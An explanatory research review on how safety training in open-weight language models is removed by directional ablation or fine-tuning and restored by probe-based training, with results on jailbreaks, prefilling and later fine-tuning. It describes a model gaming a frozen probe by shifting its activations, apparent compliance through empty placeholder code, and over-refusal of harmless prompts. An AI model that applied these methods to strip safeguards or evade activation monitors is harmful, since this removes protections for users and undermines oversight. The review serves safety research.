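# Re-aligning language models after their safety training has been removed, and what it shows about the depth of that training

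## How safety training is removed, restored and tested

Safety training teaches a large language model to decline harmful requests while still answering ordinary ones. Many developers publish their models with open weights, so anyone can download the numbers that make up the model and change them. A small change to those numbers can remove most of a model's refusals and leave its other abilities nearly intact. Further training can do the same, sometimes even when the training material is harmless. Researchers have also trained or edited refusals back into models that had lost them.

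These experiments bear on a long-standing suspicion that safety training is a thin layer over a model that can still help with anything. If refusal returns after very little training, some effect of the original safety training probably survived the removal. If refusal returns in a different form, it might be harder or easier to remove than the original.

### From base model to instruct model

A language model begins as a base model, which has learned only to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Given a question, it may answer or produce more questions, since both are plausible continuations. Developers turn it into an instruct model by training it further, normally starting with supervised fine-tuning. They show the model requests paired with written answers and adjust its weights to make each token of those answers more probable. To teach safety, they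 include unsafe requests paired with a refusal or a harmless alternative. *Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (2026) reports that this training blocks over 95% of unsafe prompts on two benchmarks but also causes false refusal, in which the model turns down harmless requests.

Preference training usually follows. Each example now holds two answers to one request, a preferred one and a rejected one, and for a harmful request the preferred answer would normally be the refusal. Earlier methods trained a separate reward model on such pairs and then ran reinforcement learning against it. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO, which replaces both steps with one loss:

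loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

π(y₊) and π(y₋) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the preferred and the rejected answer, and π₀ denotes the same probabilities under a frozen reference model, usually the model as it was when the stage began. The function σ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and β sets how closely training holds the model to the reference. At the start the two models agree, so the bracket is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If the preferred answer becomes ten times as likely and the rejected answer a tenth as likely, then with β = 0.1 the loss falls to about 0.49. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the reference serves the same purpose as an explicit penalty on drifting away. If the model has lost its refusals before this stage, the usual reference has lost them too, so DPO measures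 every change against a model that complies.

According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's developers put safety data into both stages, following safety fine-tuning with a DPO stage that included adversarial and borderline requests. Each stage's contribution is easier to see in the open model family Olmo 3, because its developers release the intermediate checkpoints and *Olmo 3* (2025) lists safety scores for each one. According to *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), the Olmo 3 recipe uses 2.1 million supervised fine-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. About 11,000 of the examples and 2,200 of the pairs come from CoCoNot, one of the recipe's sources of safety data.

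Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, measured the 7-billion-parameter versions after each training stage on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should decline. The base model gave harmful help in 39.0% of cases, though it did not necessarily refuse the rest, since a model that only continues text can also wander off the subject. The rate fell to 3.0% after supervised fine-tuning and rose after DPO. It was 3.9% in the final instruct model, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. On a second benchmark, the rate fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and then rose to 9.8% over the same stages. In this family, nearly all of the measured safety comes from supervised fine-tuning, and later stages can undo some of it.

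### The refusal direction

A language model represents each token as a list of several thousand numbers, called its activation, which each layer reads and adds to. We can think of this list as a point in a space with that many dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) averaged the activations for harmful instructions and for harmless ones, then subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. The result is an arrow in that space pointing from harmless to harmful.

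"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters and found that a single direction in each model's activations controlled refusal. Without intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. Removing the component along that direction reduced refusals and led the models to produce unsafe answers. Adding the direction to the activations increased refusals of 100 harmless instructions. With it added, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

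The erasing operation is directional ablation, and its geometry is simple. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, and h an activation. Ablation replaces h with

h′ = h − r(r·h)

where the dot product r·h measures how far h extends along r. Suppose, in two dimensions, that harmful requests have the average activation (5, 5) and harmless ones (2, 1). The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r = (0.6, 0.8). For the harmful average, r·h = 3 + 4 = 7, and h′ = (5, 5) − 7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). For the harmless average, r·h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8), which is again (0.8, −0.6). The two averages now coincide, and nothing downstream can tell them apart. In two dimensions that destroys half of the information. In a space of thousands it removes one coordinate, which helps to explain why so much else survives.

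Making this change permanent in the weights of an instruct model produces an ablated model, and the edit is often called abliteration. Arditi and colleagues found that ablated models scored almost as well as the originals on general tests. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, compared with 79.9% for the original. The consistent exception was TruthfulQA, which asks about misconceptions and conspiracy theories. The same model's score there fell from 61.8% to 59.5%. The team described the work as closer to an existence proof than to a study of how best to find the direction, and left open whether the direction represents refusal, harm or danger.

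### More than one direction

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) later searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They found whole cones of these directions, with up to five dimensions, in every Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. Each cone consists of all the mixtures that can be made from a few basis directions without using negative weights, and every mixture controlled refusal.

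The usual check, that two basis directions are at right angles, does not establish that they belong to separate mechanisms. Wollschläger and colleagues showed that erasing one direction weakened a perpendicular one in later layers, because the layers between mix the two. They therefore set a stricter condition, representational independence, under which erasing either direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met this condition. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing more of them together weakened refusal further, as one would expect if each contributed separately to refusal.

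The effect of removing a single direction also seems to depend on model size. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, reports that it suppresses refusal in small Qwen3 models but leaves most refusal intact in the 8-billion- and 14-billion-parameter versions.

A model also refuses for many reasons. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 categories of refusal, including hate speech, unanswerable questions and requests for professional advice. They compared the directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Typical values were 0.4 to 0.6. Yet pushing activations along any of the 11 had much the same effect on how often the model refused, and the choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal.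 Joad and colleagues decomposed activations into sparse features and explain this result by a core of features common to all refusals and a long tail of specialised ones. Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) reached a similar view in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, using 213 matched sets of prompts. The directions for admitting ignorance and for declining on safety grounds had a peak cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, and the differences between them grew clearer in the upper layers.

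The single-direction result still holds after these findings, but it shows only that one direction can control a behaviour, not that the direction is the whole mechanism behind it. An ablated model may keep many of the components that once produced refusals, and retraining may reuse them. When old refusals are compared with new ones, a low cosine similarity between two refusal directions does not establish that two mechanisms exist, since the 11 directions above had low cosine similarities and still acted much like a single control.

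### Recognising harm without refusing

A model can represent a request as harmful and still comply. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a harmfulness direction in the model's activations that is distinct from the refusal direction. The harm signal appears at the last token of the user's instruction, and the refusal signal appears slightly later, at the formatting tokens that close the prompt. To show that the two directions have different effects, the team appended the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to harmless instructions. According to the team's LessWrong post, *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, pushing activations along the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing them along the refusal direction generally left the "No" in place, although the same push makes a model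 refuse ordinary requests.

This separation persists after training meant to break it. Zhao and colleagues examined models fine-tuned to accept harmful instructions and found that their internal judgement of harm had barely changed. The fine-tuning had changed how the models used that judgement.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tracked the harm and refusal directions across a model's layers and as the model wrote its answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are close together around the middle layers and separate in the late ones, and the broader pattern recurs in five model families. A model can also fail to detect the harm in a disguised request until it is already writing the harmful answer, too late to switch to a refusal. The harm signal during the answer was weaker for attacks that hide the request in computer code. Because the two directions are close in the middle layers,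 ablating the refusal direction at every layer may also remove some of the harm signal.

*SafeDepth* (2026) adds a causal test. A probe (a small classifier that reads activations) at layer 16 strongly marked a prompt as harmful, and reversing one later decision about the model's execution path was enough to change whether the answer was safe. The effect is selective, since the same kind of intervention left another 170 refusals unchanged.

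A model that has stopped refusing harmful requests may have lost the ability to recognise harm, or only the link between recognising it and refusing. Its outward behaviour doesn't show which. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) makes this point about encoded requests and notes that the two failures call for opposite remedies, repairing the link if only that has failed and supplying more or better safety data if the model can't recognise the harm. The paper tried to tell the two failures apart with an internal probe but withdrew the attempt.

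### Edits and erosion, recovered and layered safety

Safety training can be removed by a targeted edit or eroded by fine-tuning. The standard targeted edit is directional ablation, which deletes a known component, needs no examples of harmful answers, and gives a researcher a definite place to look when refusal returns. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once. Arditi and colleagues recount earlier studies showing that a modest amount of training on harmful examples undoes refusal, and that training on benign data can weaken it too. The internal damage may still be slight. They cite an experiment in which a model fine-tuned to be less toxic returned to its old behaviour after researchers rescaled a small number of weights. An ablated model and a fine-tuned one can give harmful answers at the same rate but be quite different internally, so a result about recovery from one method does not automatically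 apply to the other.

Recovered safety is safe behaviour that someone has trained or edited back into a model that had lost it. Layered safety is extra safety training on an instruct model that already refuses. Even with identical data, the two can push on the weights with very different strength. Supervised fine-tuning pushes up the score of a correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. For a model that would open its reply with a refusal at p = 0.99, 1 − p is 0.01. For an ablated model at p = 0.05, it is 0.95, so the push is 95 times as strong. This is a reason to expect recovered safety to change a model more, though a larger change could just as easily be a cruder one.

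The first question is whether recovered safety works by a different internal mechanism or whether training switches the old one back on. The second is whether a model with recovered safety is harder to break than a model with layered safety. Answering one doesn't settle the other, because training might make the old mechanism stronger than before or create a new one that is just as fragile as the one it replaced.

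### Four meanings of "deep"

Researchers often put the second question as one about depth, and they use the word in at least four ways.

| Sense of "deep" | What it means | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Token depth | Safety training still changes what the model is likely to say well into an answer | Prefilling: begin a harmful answer for the model and see whether it turns back |
| Internal spread | Many separate components contribute to refusal | Erase one direction and count the refusals that remain |
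| Durability | Safe behaviour survives later changes to the weights | Fine-tune the model, on harmless data for instance, and ask again |
| Slow relearning | A lost behaviour needs about as much training to return as it needed at first | Compare the examples or steps required each time |

The last sense is ambiguous because it describes how easily something is undone, which could be either the safety training or its removal. Fast relearning can therefore be a good or a bad sign. If an ablated model needs very few examples to refuse again, the ablation was shallow, and some of the original safety training must have survived it. But the safety training itself was shallow if a safe model needs very few examples to become harmful.

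A model's safety training can look deep on one test and shallow on another because the tests disturb different things. Prefilling changes the text but not the weights, so a model might learn to recover from any harmful opening and still lose that skill after brief fine-tuning. The larger Qwen3 models that Winninger tested keep most of their refusals after one direction is removed. This shows that refusal is spread more widely inside those models, but it doesn't show how they would respond if a user wrote the first sentence of the answer. Parts of the same model can also differ in durability, as in the models that Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned, where harm recognition lasted but refusal did not.

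### How the experiments measure safety

The most common measure is attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that receive a harmful answer. The rate depends heavily on which judge decides whether an answer is harmful. The simplest judge is keyword matching, which counts an attack as successful if the answer lacks "I'm sorry" or a similar phrase. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) checked several judges against human ratings of 1,361 answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, keyword matching overstated harm by 0.48 on average, while the paper's own rubric, StrongREJECT, was off by 0.01.

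StrongREJECT asks a language model whether the answer refuses, and how specific and how convincing it is, each from 1 to 5. After rescaling both ratings to run from 0 to 1,

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

with "refused" equal to 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal therefore scores 0, and an answer rated 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. An average StrongREJECT score is not an attack success rate. Ten answers that score 0.4 each have an average of 0.4, and a success rate of zero if success means a score above 0.5.

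A low score can also come from incompetence. Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks tend to make models less capable as well as less guarded. Clumsy retraining could also reduce capability, so any claim of recovered safety needs a test of general ability. Some answers are also impossible to score clearly. Winninger, who names measurement as the study's main problem, gives the example of instructions for a bomb made mainly of soap.

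Different judges can produce very different success rates for the same attack. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) put harmful requests to three models in languages with little training data. The attack's success rate was 96.0% with keyword matching and 2.7% with a judge following the StrongREJECT instructions. For one of the models, 31 of the 50 answers they reviewed only translated the request back into English.

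Repeating a request raises the chance that a model will comply at least once. If it complies with probability p on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K, which for p = 1% reaches about 60% after 90 tries. When Nguyen and colleagues put 50 plain requests to Llama 2 7B in the main benchmark, the StrongREJECT-style judge found no successes. When they sampled 100 responses to each request, with the wording unchanged, it found at least one success for half of the requests. Many experiments on recovered safety use far fewer samples, so a reported rate near zero should come with that caveat.

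Finally, a model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, so that measure alone is not enough. For Llama 3, Meta's developers therefore tracked both the violation rate on harmful prompts and the false refusal rate on harmless ones, as *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes. When Joad and colleagues turned a safety direction up high in Gemma 2 9B, the model refused all 100 of the harmful prompts in their test and all 100 of the harmless ones.

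## Training an ablated Llama 3 8B to be safe again

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to comparing recovered safety with the original safety. A team from ETH Zurich and research institutes in Tübingen trained an ablated version of Llama 3 8B Instruct to be safe again and tested it alongside the original model. They also ran the same training on Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which follows instructions but never learned to refuse.

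The retrained Llama resists jailbreaks better than the original does, and a second ablation barely affects it. But fine-tuning it on harmless conversations eliminates its safety, while the same fine-tuning leaves the original model's safety almost intact.

### Training on activations instead of text

The team worried that a model trained on example answers could learn to write text that looks safe without adopting the intended behaviour, so they used no example refusals. The only safety signal came from probes, which used the model's activations to classify the answer in progress as harmful or not.

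The simplest probe is linear. It gives an activation h the score

z = w·h + b

and a positive score means "harmful". Here w is a direction in the space of activations, and b sets where along that direction the boundary lies. To fit both, the team ran 750 harmful and 750 benign answers through the model and gave every token the label of its answer, y = +1 for harmful and y = −1 for benign. They then minimised the hinge loss, which is the average over tokens of

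max(0, 1 − y·z)

A harmful token that scores 0.3 adds 0.7 to the loss, and one that scores 1 or more adds nothing. The probe therefore has to separate the two kinds of text by a clear margin.

Next, the probe stays fixed while the model changes. At each of 50 training steps, the model writes its own answers to eight harmful and eight benign prompts, and the probe scores every token of those answers at layer 19. Training adjusts the model to reduce

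average of max(0, 1 + z) + β · KL

A token that scores 0.5 now has a loss of 1.5, one that scores −0.4 has a loss of 0.6, and one at −1 or below has a loss of zero. This loss pushes activations toward the benign side of the boundary, but it contains no information about what a good answer to a harmful request would look like. Training changes only a LoRA adapter, a small set of weights added to the original ones, which stay fixed.

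The second term is an anchor that protects the model's other abilities. KL divergence compares the next-token probabilities of the starting model, p₀, with those of the model in training, p:

KL = Σ p₀ · log(p₀ / p)

The sum runs over all possible next tokens and equals zero when the two models' predictions match. The team computed it only on harmless exchanges, so it preserves ordinary helpfulness without restraining the answers to harmful requests. DPO restrains those answers too, because its reference model complies with harmful requests.

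The strongest model in the study used 16 probes, each a linear test. The team first passed each activation through a small extra layer, which allows curved boundaries between harmful and harmless activations, and then applied the probes to the result. A token counts as harmful if any probe is positive. The exact number of probes seems to matter little, since on Mistral, versions with between 1 and 64 probes had largely overlapping trade-offs between safety and ability.

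### Why a fixed probe fails

The team compared three ways of treating the probes during training: keeping them frozen, updating them from their current weights after every change to the model, or discarding them after every change and training new ones from scratch. The last two methods both reused the original labelled answers, which were run through the model again after each change.

With frozen probes, the probe loss fell to zero but the average StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40. This can happen if the model shifts all its activations together. Suppose harmful answers have an average probe score of +2 and benign ones −2. A shift that lowers every score by 4 changes the averages to −2 and −6. Both groups are then beyond the margin, so the loss is zero. But the averages are still 4 apart, so later layers can separate the two kinds of answer as easily as before, and the model's behaviour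 can stay the same.

The team observed this pattern in the activations, where harmful and benign answers moved together across the fixed boundary but remained separable throughout. They describe it as a case of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target.

Updating the probes prevents this escape because each refit puts the boundary back between the two groups. The probes' direction turned by up to about 90 degrees during training. The choice of refitting data may also help, although the team didn't test this. Each refit finds where a fixed set of harmful texts now lies in the model's activations. If the boundary keeps following those texts, the most lasting way for the model to keep its own answers clear of it is to stop producing answers that resemble them.

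### Resistance to jailbreaks

For each method, the team kept the checkpoint with the lowest (safest) StrongREJECT score on 100 JailbreakBench prompts, among those that retained at least 95% of the starting model's general ability. They then tested the chosen checkpoints on 40 requests from another benchmark, ClearHarm, in three ways: asking directly, prefilling, and using GCG, an automated attack that searches for a string of tokens to append to the request.

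| Model | Direct request | GCG | Prefilling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated Llama 3 8B (starting point) | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.72 |
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.59 |
| Ablated, then DPO with 750 pairs | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.73 |
| Ablated, then DPO with 5,000 pairs | 0.59 | 0.08 | 0.76 |
| Ablated, then one frozen probe | 0.53 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Ablated, then one updated probe | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.14 |
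| Ablated, then one retrained probe | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Ablated, then 16 frozen probes | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| Ablated, then 16 updated probes | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Ablated, then 16 retrained probes | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.27 |

The 16-probe model with continuous updates most clearly outperforms the original Instruct model under prefilling, where it scores 0.07 and the original scores 0.59. The original refuses most direct requests but often continues a harmful answer that someone has started for it. The two models' scores on direct requests and under GCG are too close to rank, given a standard error of about 0.05. That estimate is based on 40 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.30, which the Instruct model's scores had in another of the team's tests.

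A low GCG score is weak evidence of robustness. The ablated model, which has no refusals to overcome, scores 0.76 when asked directly but only 0.34 under the attack, probably because the appended string garbles a request that the model would have answered anyway. DPO with 750 pairs has the lowest GCG score in the table, but an attacker could leave out the string and get answers that average 0.52. A fairer summary is each model's worst score across the three columns, which is 0.76 for the ablated model, 0.59 for the original, 0.73 for DPO with 750 pairs and 0.07 for the 16-probe model.

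None of these attacks was designed to defeat probe training. The team cites earlier work in which attacks optimised against activation-based defences got past them, and presents its own results as a proof of concept.

General ability held up reasonably well. The 16-probe model scored 0.62 on MMLU, compared with 0.61 for the ablated model. It scored 0.56 compared with 0.50 on grade-school mathematics, and 0.51 compared with 0.58 on an instruction-following test. The last two tests used only 100 items each, so differences of this size could be due to chance.

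### The starting point or the training signal?

Unlike the original Instruct model, the retrained model lost its refusals and then regained safe behaviour, and it learned that behaviour from probes instead of example answers. Comparing the two models can't show which of these differences matters, but the prefilling scores from the same study help narrow it down.

| Starting point | No further training | DPO, 750 pairs | 16 updated probes |
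|---|---|---|---|
| Ablated Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Original Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.59 | not run | not run |
| Mistral 7B, never trained to refuse | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

DPO leaves the ablated model as vulnerable to prefilling as before, while probe training on the same model removes nearly all of that vulnerability. Probe training also works at least as well on Mistral, which did not refuse to begin with. Both comparisons suggest that the robustness comes from the probes and that ablating the model first adds little or nothing. Mistral is an imperfect control because it comes from a different developer and differs from Llama in much more than its safety training. A better control would be a version of Llama 3 8B that was trained to follow instructions but was never trained to refuse.

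The DPO results also count against the idea that traces of the old safety training make an ablated model easier to re-align. On direct requests, 750 pairs cut Mistral's score from 0.73 to 0.15, but the ablated Llama's only from 0.76 to 0.52. With 5,000 pairs, Mistral scored 0.11 and the ablated Llama 0.59. If such traces helped, the ablated Llama should have done better than Mistral, which had never learned to refuse. The compliant reference model can't explain the difference, since Mistral had one too. But the two models also differ in other ways. In addition, the preferred answers in the training data were harmless answers of any kind, so training on them may have made little use of whatever remained of Llama's refusal mechanism.

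No one in the study trained the original Instruct model with probes, but an earlier experiment gives some idea of what might have happened. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained the intact Llama 3 8B Instruct directly on its activations. Their loss pushed the activations for harmful text towards right angles with their original values and kept the activations for harmless text where they were. The success rate of prefilling attacks fell from 84.9% to 3.3%, with almost no change on a test of conversation quality. These rates can't be compared with StrongREJECT scores, but they show that training on activations can protect a model against prefilling without first removing its refusals.

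The missing experiment would also be harder to run than it sounds. Probe training uses harmful answers that the model itself writes. An intact Instruct model refuses most harmful prompts, so its answers would already look benign to the probes and it would learn very little from the loss. Zou and colleagues had a similar problem with Llama 3, so they deleted the harmful requests from their training examples and kept the harmful answers, which got the text past the refusal mechanism. Ablation removes that mechanism in advance, so it may make probe training easier to run even if it does nothing to make the resulting safety stronger.

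### Redirection, empty compliance and broken text

The original Llama refuses a request for bomb-making instructions. After probe training, the ablated version responds that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gives a recipe for chicken fajitas. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that explicit refusals make up at most 1% of answers at the selected checkpoints with updated probes.

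The team sorted answers to harmful prompts into categories, using simple rules to catch broken text and a language model to judge the rest. Many answers redirected the request. When asked to harass a colleague, for example, the model wrote a supportive message instead. Others only appeared to comply, for example by giving a program that consisted of placeholders or called functions that don't exist. A large share of the answers, particularly from Mistral, were broken text. One introduced a strategy for writing fake reviews and then counted upwards from 1 until it ran out of space.

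An earlier ICML abstract with the same design, *Fine-tuning with Harmfulness Probes Leads to Natural Refusals*, calls this behaviour soft refusal. Some of the answers barely fit the term. One model responded to a request about manipulating someone into suicide by calling it a "wonderful topic" and then listing ways to support a person in distress. The reply contained no harmful instructions, but a developer would hardly accept it as safe.

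StrongREJECT counts broken text as safe. A word loop is not a refusal, but a judge should give it the lowest ratings for specificity and convincingness, so it scores 0, as a clear refusal does. That is fair if the only concern is whether an attacker receives usable help. But a word loop is much weaker evidence than a refusal that the model has learned how to respond to harmful requests, because later training that makes the model fluent again might also bring back the harmful answers.

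Other judges make the opposite mistake. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on multiple-choice questions and then gave them safety prompts. Some models replied with single characters, and Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, marked many of those replies as unsafe. Measured harmfulness rose as the text became less coherent. They conclude that the judge was scoring a lack of capability as a lack of safety, and they measure capability and coherence alongside safety. A single harmfulness score is not enough to evaluate a model that produces as much broken text as these do.

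The usual test for overcaution can also miss failures, because it counts refusals and the retrained model hardly ever refuses. On 250 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, the 16-probe Llama refused fully or partly in 6% of cases, compared with 3% for the original. If it misread a harmless question or answered it with broken text, the refusal rate might not show it. The scores on general ability limit how common such failures can be on ordinary tasks, but those tasks don't sound dangerous, so the same limit may not hold for prompts that do.

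Training against probes doesn't always produce broken text. The team also used the method to reduce lying in Qwen3 14B, using a benchmark that pressures models to contradict what they otherwise state as true. With 16 updated probes, the share of honest answers rose from 0.47 to 0.70, and the answers remained coherent. The results may differ because Qwen had a good alternative that was easy to find, since it could replace a lie with the truth it already states when not under pressure. The ablated Llama had lost its ready-made alternative to a harmful answer, and the probes didn't supply another.

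### Harmfulness remains readable

Training against a detector could teach a model to hide what the detector is meant to find. Some people in AI safety therefore call the use of interpretability tools in training "the most forbidden technique". But *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (Nanda, 2026) argues that the approach could plausibly help safety, so researchers should find out whether it does.

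In this experiment, the harm signal was still detectable after training. The team fitted new linear probes and measured their AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random harmful answer above a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.89 for the ablated Llama and 0.87 after training with 16 updated probes. On data unrelated to the training or the main tests, it went from 0.95 to 0.94. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, had similarly found that probes retrained after optimisation recovered high accuracy at detecting toxicity.

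The ablated model had stopped refusing, yet its activations still clearly distinguished harmful answers from benign ones. This fits the finding by Zhao and colleagues that models encode harm and refusal separately, and it explains why the probes had a signal to train on. Probe training seems to have connected this surviving signal to new behaviour, but this is an inference, because a probe can show that information is present without showing that the model uses it.

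### A second ablation

If training had just restored the old refusal mechanism, ablating the model again should remove it. The team ablated each model and scored it on direct requests before and after. The original Instruct model's score rose from 0.09 to 0.76. The 16-probe model's score rose from 0.13 to 0.17, and the score of the version with one updated probe rose from 0.35 to 0.36.

The 16-probe model's starting score is 0.13 here, 0.05 in the jailbreak test and 0.09 in the fine-tuning test below, although all three use the same checkpoint and the same 40 requests. The fine-tuning test used a newer version of the judge, but that doesn't explain the difference between 0.13 and 0.05, so scores are comparable only within the same test.

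This is the study's best evidence that recovered safety can work differently from the original. The 16-probe model avoids complying without depending on the kind of direction that controls refusal in the original. When the team instead retrained a single probe from scratch at every step, the resulting Llama's harmfulness rose from 0.20 to 0.42 after ablation, and both Mistral models trained that way also became clearly more harmful.

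The test was easier for the probe-trained models than it looks, because they almost never refuse, which left little refusal for ablation to target. Their redirections and broken answers might depend on a different direction, which an attack designed for them could remove. The team didn't try such an attack. They tracked how the probes' directions turned during training, but not whether the models started using the original refusal direction again. The result rules out a simple return of the old behaviour, but doesn't identify the mechanism that replaced it.

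### Fine-tuning reverses the result

Further training removes the retrained model's advantage. The team fine-tuned the original Instruct model and four probe-trained versions of Llama on 400 conversations, varying the share of harmful ones from none to all. They repeated each run with three random seeds and then gave the models the 40 harmful requests directly.

| Harmful share of the conversations | Original Instruct | Ablated, then 16 updated probes |
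|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| 0% | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| 20% | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| 40% | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| 60% | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| 80% | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 100% | 0.82 | 0.75 |

After fine-tuning on entirely harmless conversations, the original model barely changed, but the 16-probe model became about as harmful as the ablated model had been. The other three probe-trained models also lost their safety. Once a fifth of the conversations were harmful, the original model lost its safety too. From that point on, the 16-probe model was less harmful than the original by up to 0.20, but this difference has little practical value because both models gave harmful help to most requests. Developers are most likely to run into the harmless case by accident, because they often fine-tune open models for ordinary purposes.

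The probe-trained model is the ablated model with a small LoRA update merged into its weights, and the team suggests that further fine-tuning may override that update. The original model's safety came from far more extensive training. The team did not test this explanation, but if it is right, any safety added to an ablated model with a small update should be equally fragile, whether or not probes were used.

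The broken text suggests another possibility, that training on harmless conversations directly undoes the probe-trained model's safety. This model often avoids harm by changing the subject or becoming incoherent, and training it to give complete and relevant answers pushes it toward nearly the opposite behavior. The original model's refusals are already fluent and relevant, so the same conversations needn't conflict with them.

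Evidence from an intact model suggests that training on activations isn't enough to cause the collapse. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on harmless text, both as released and after extra safety training on its activations. The standard model then averaged 0.35, and the version with extra training averaged 0.26. Although this fine-tuning affected the standard model more than the probe study's did, where it reached only 0.12, the version with activation training stayed far below 0.83. Its original refusals were still intact and may have protected it. The protection didn't extend to malicious fine-tuning, after which both versions averaged 0.85. The comparison is only suggestive, because *TamperBench* used different data and a different method of activation training.

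Fine-tuning the DPO-trained Mistral on harmless data could help to separate the explanations. DPO with 750 pairs had made that model fairly safe on direct requests, using the same training setup as the probe models. If the harmless fine-tuning destroyed its safety too, the small update would be the more likely cause; otherwise, it would more likely be the behaviour taught to the probe models.

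## Adding safety data to instruct models that already refuse

Fine-tuning can damage a model's safety even when nobody intends it to, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They trained Llama 2 7B Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo on an ordinary instruction-following dataset, then made 330 requests that the models' developers prohibit in their usage policies. The share of requests that received answers with the worst possible harmfulness rating rose from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama and from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The team suggested that the models had forgotten some of their safety training, or that training for helpfulness works against harmlessness.

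When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the same fine-tuning of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8%. With 1,000 examples it was 22.1%, still four times the rate before fine-tuning. *AsFT* (2025) compared two defences that rely on safety data and found that both worked well only within a narrow range of learning rates.

These defences add safety data during fine-tuning. A developer could also add it beforehand, so that the model starts with stronger refusals. This layered safety can be compared with the safety that the re-aligned Llama recovered and that harmless conversations then erased.

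### More refusals before fine-tuning

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, compared three versions each of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct: the released model, one with extra safety training on 256 examples, and one with extra safety training on about 10,000 harmful requests, each paired with an explicit refusal by GPT-4o. The team then fine-tuned every version on benign instruction data. Some runs used full fine-tuning, which changes all of a model's weights, and others used LoRA. The team tested the resulting models on the 330 requests from the 2023 study, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over two random seeds.

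| Version | Before | Full, 100 examples | Full, 5,000 examples | LoRA, 100 examples | LoRA, 5,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 71.2 | 2.4 | 44.8 |
| Llama + 256 | 0 | 85.7 | 74.8 | 24.5 | 58.8 |
| Llama + 10,000 | 0 | 59.6 | 67.6 | 11.0 | 31.2 |
| Qwen, as released | 7.3 | 63.6 | 57.9 | 4.5 | 9.1 |
| Qwen + 256 | 0 | 72.4 | 69.4 | 0.1 | 21.2 |
| Qwen + 10,000 | 0 | 67.5 | 57.6 | 2.5 | 16.7 |

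Both layered versions of each model had a perfect score before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on 100 benign examples then made every version comply with most of the harmful requests.

The 256 extra examples seem to have made the models less safe after benign fine-tuning. The versions with these examples were more harmful than the released models in seven of the table's eight comparisons, all except Qwen after LoRA on 100 examples. The 10,000 extra examples made Llama safer in three of four comparisons, but after LoRA on 100 examples the released Llama was safer. A developer who chose between these models by their scores before fine-tuning would often have chosen the less durable one.

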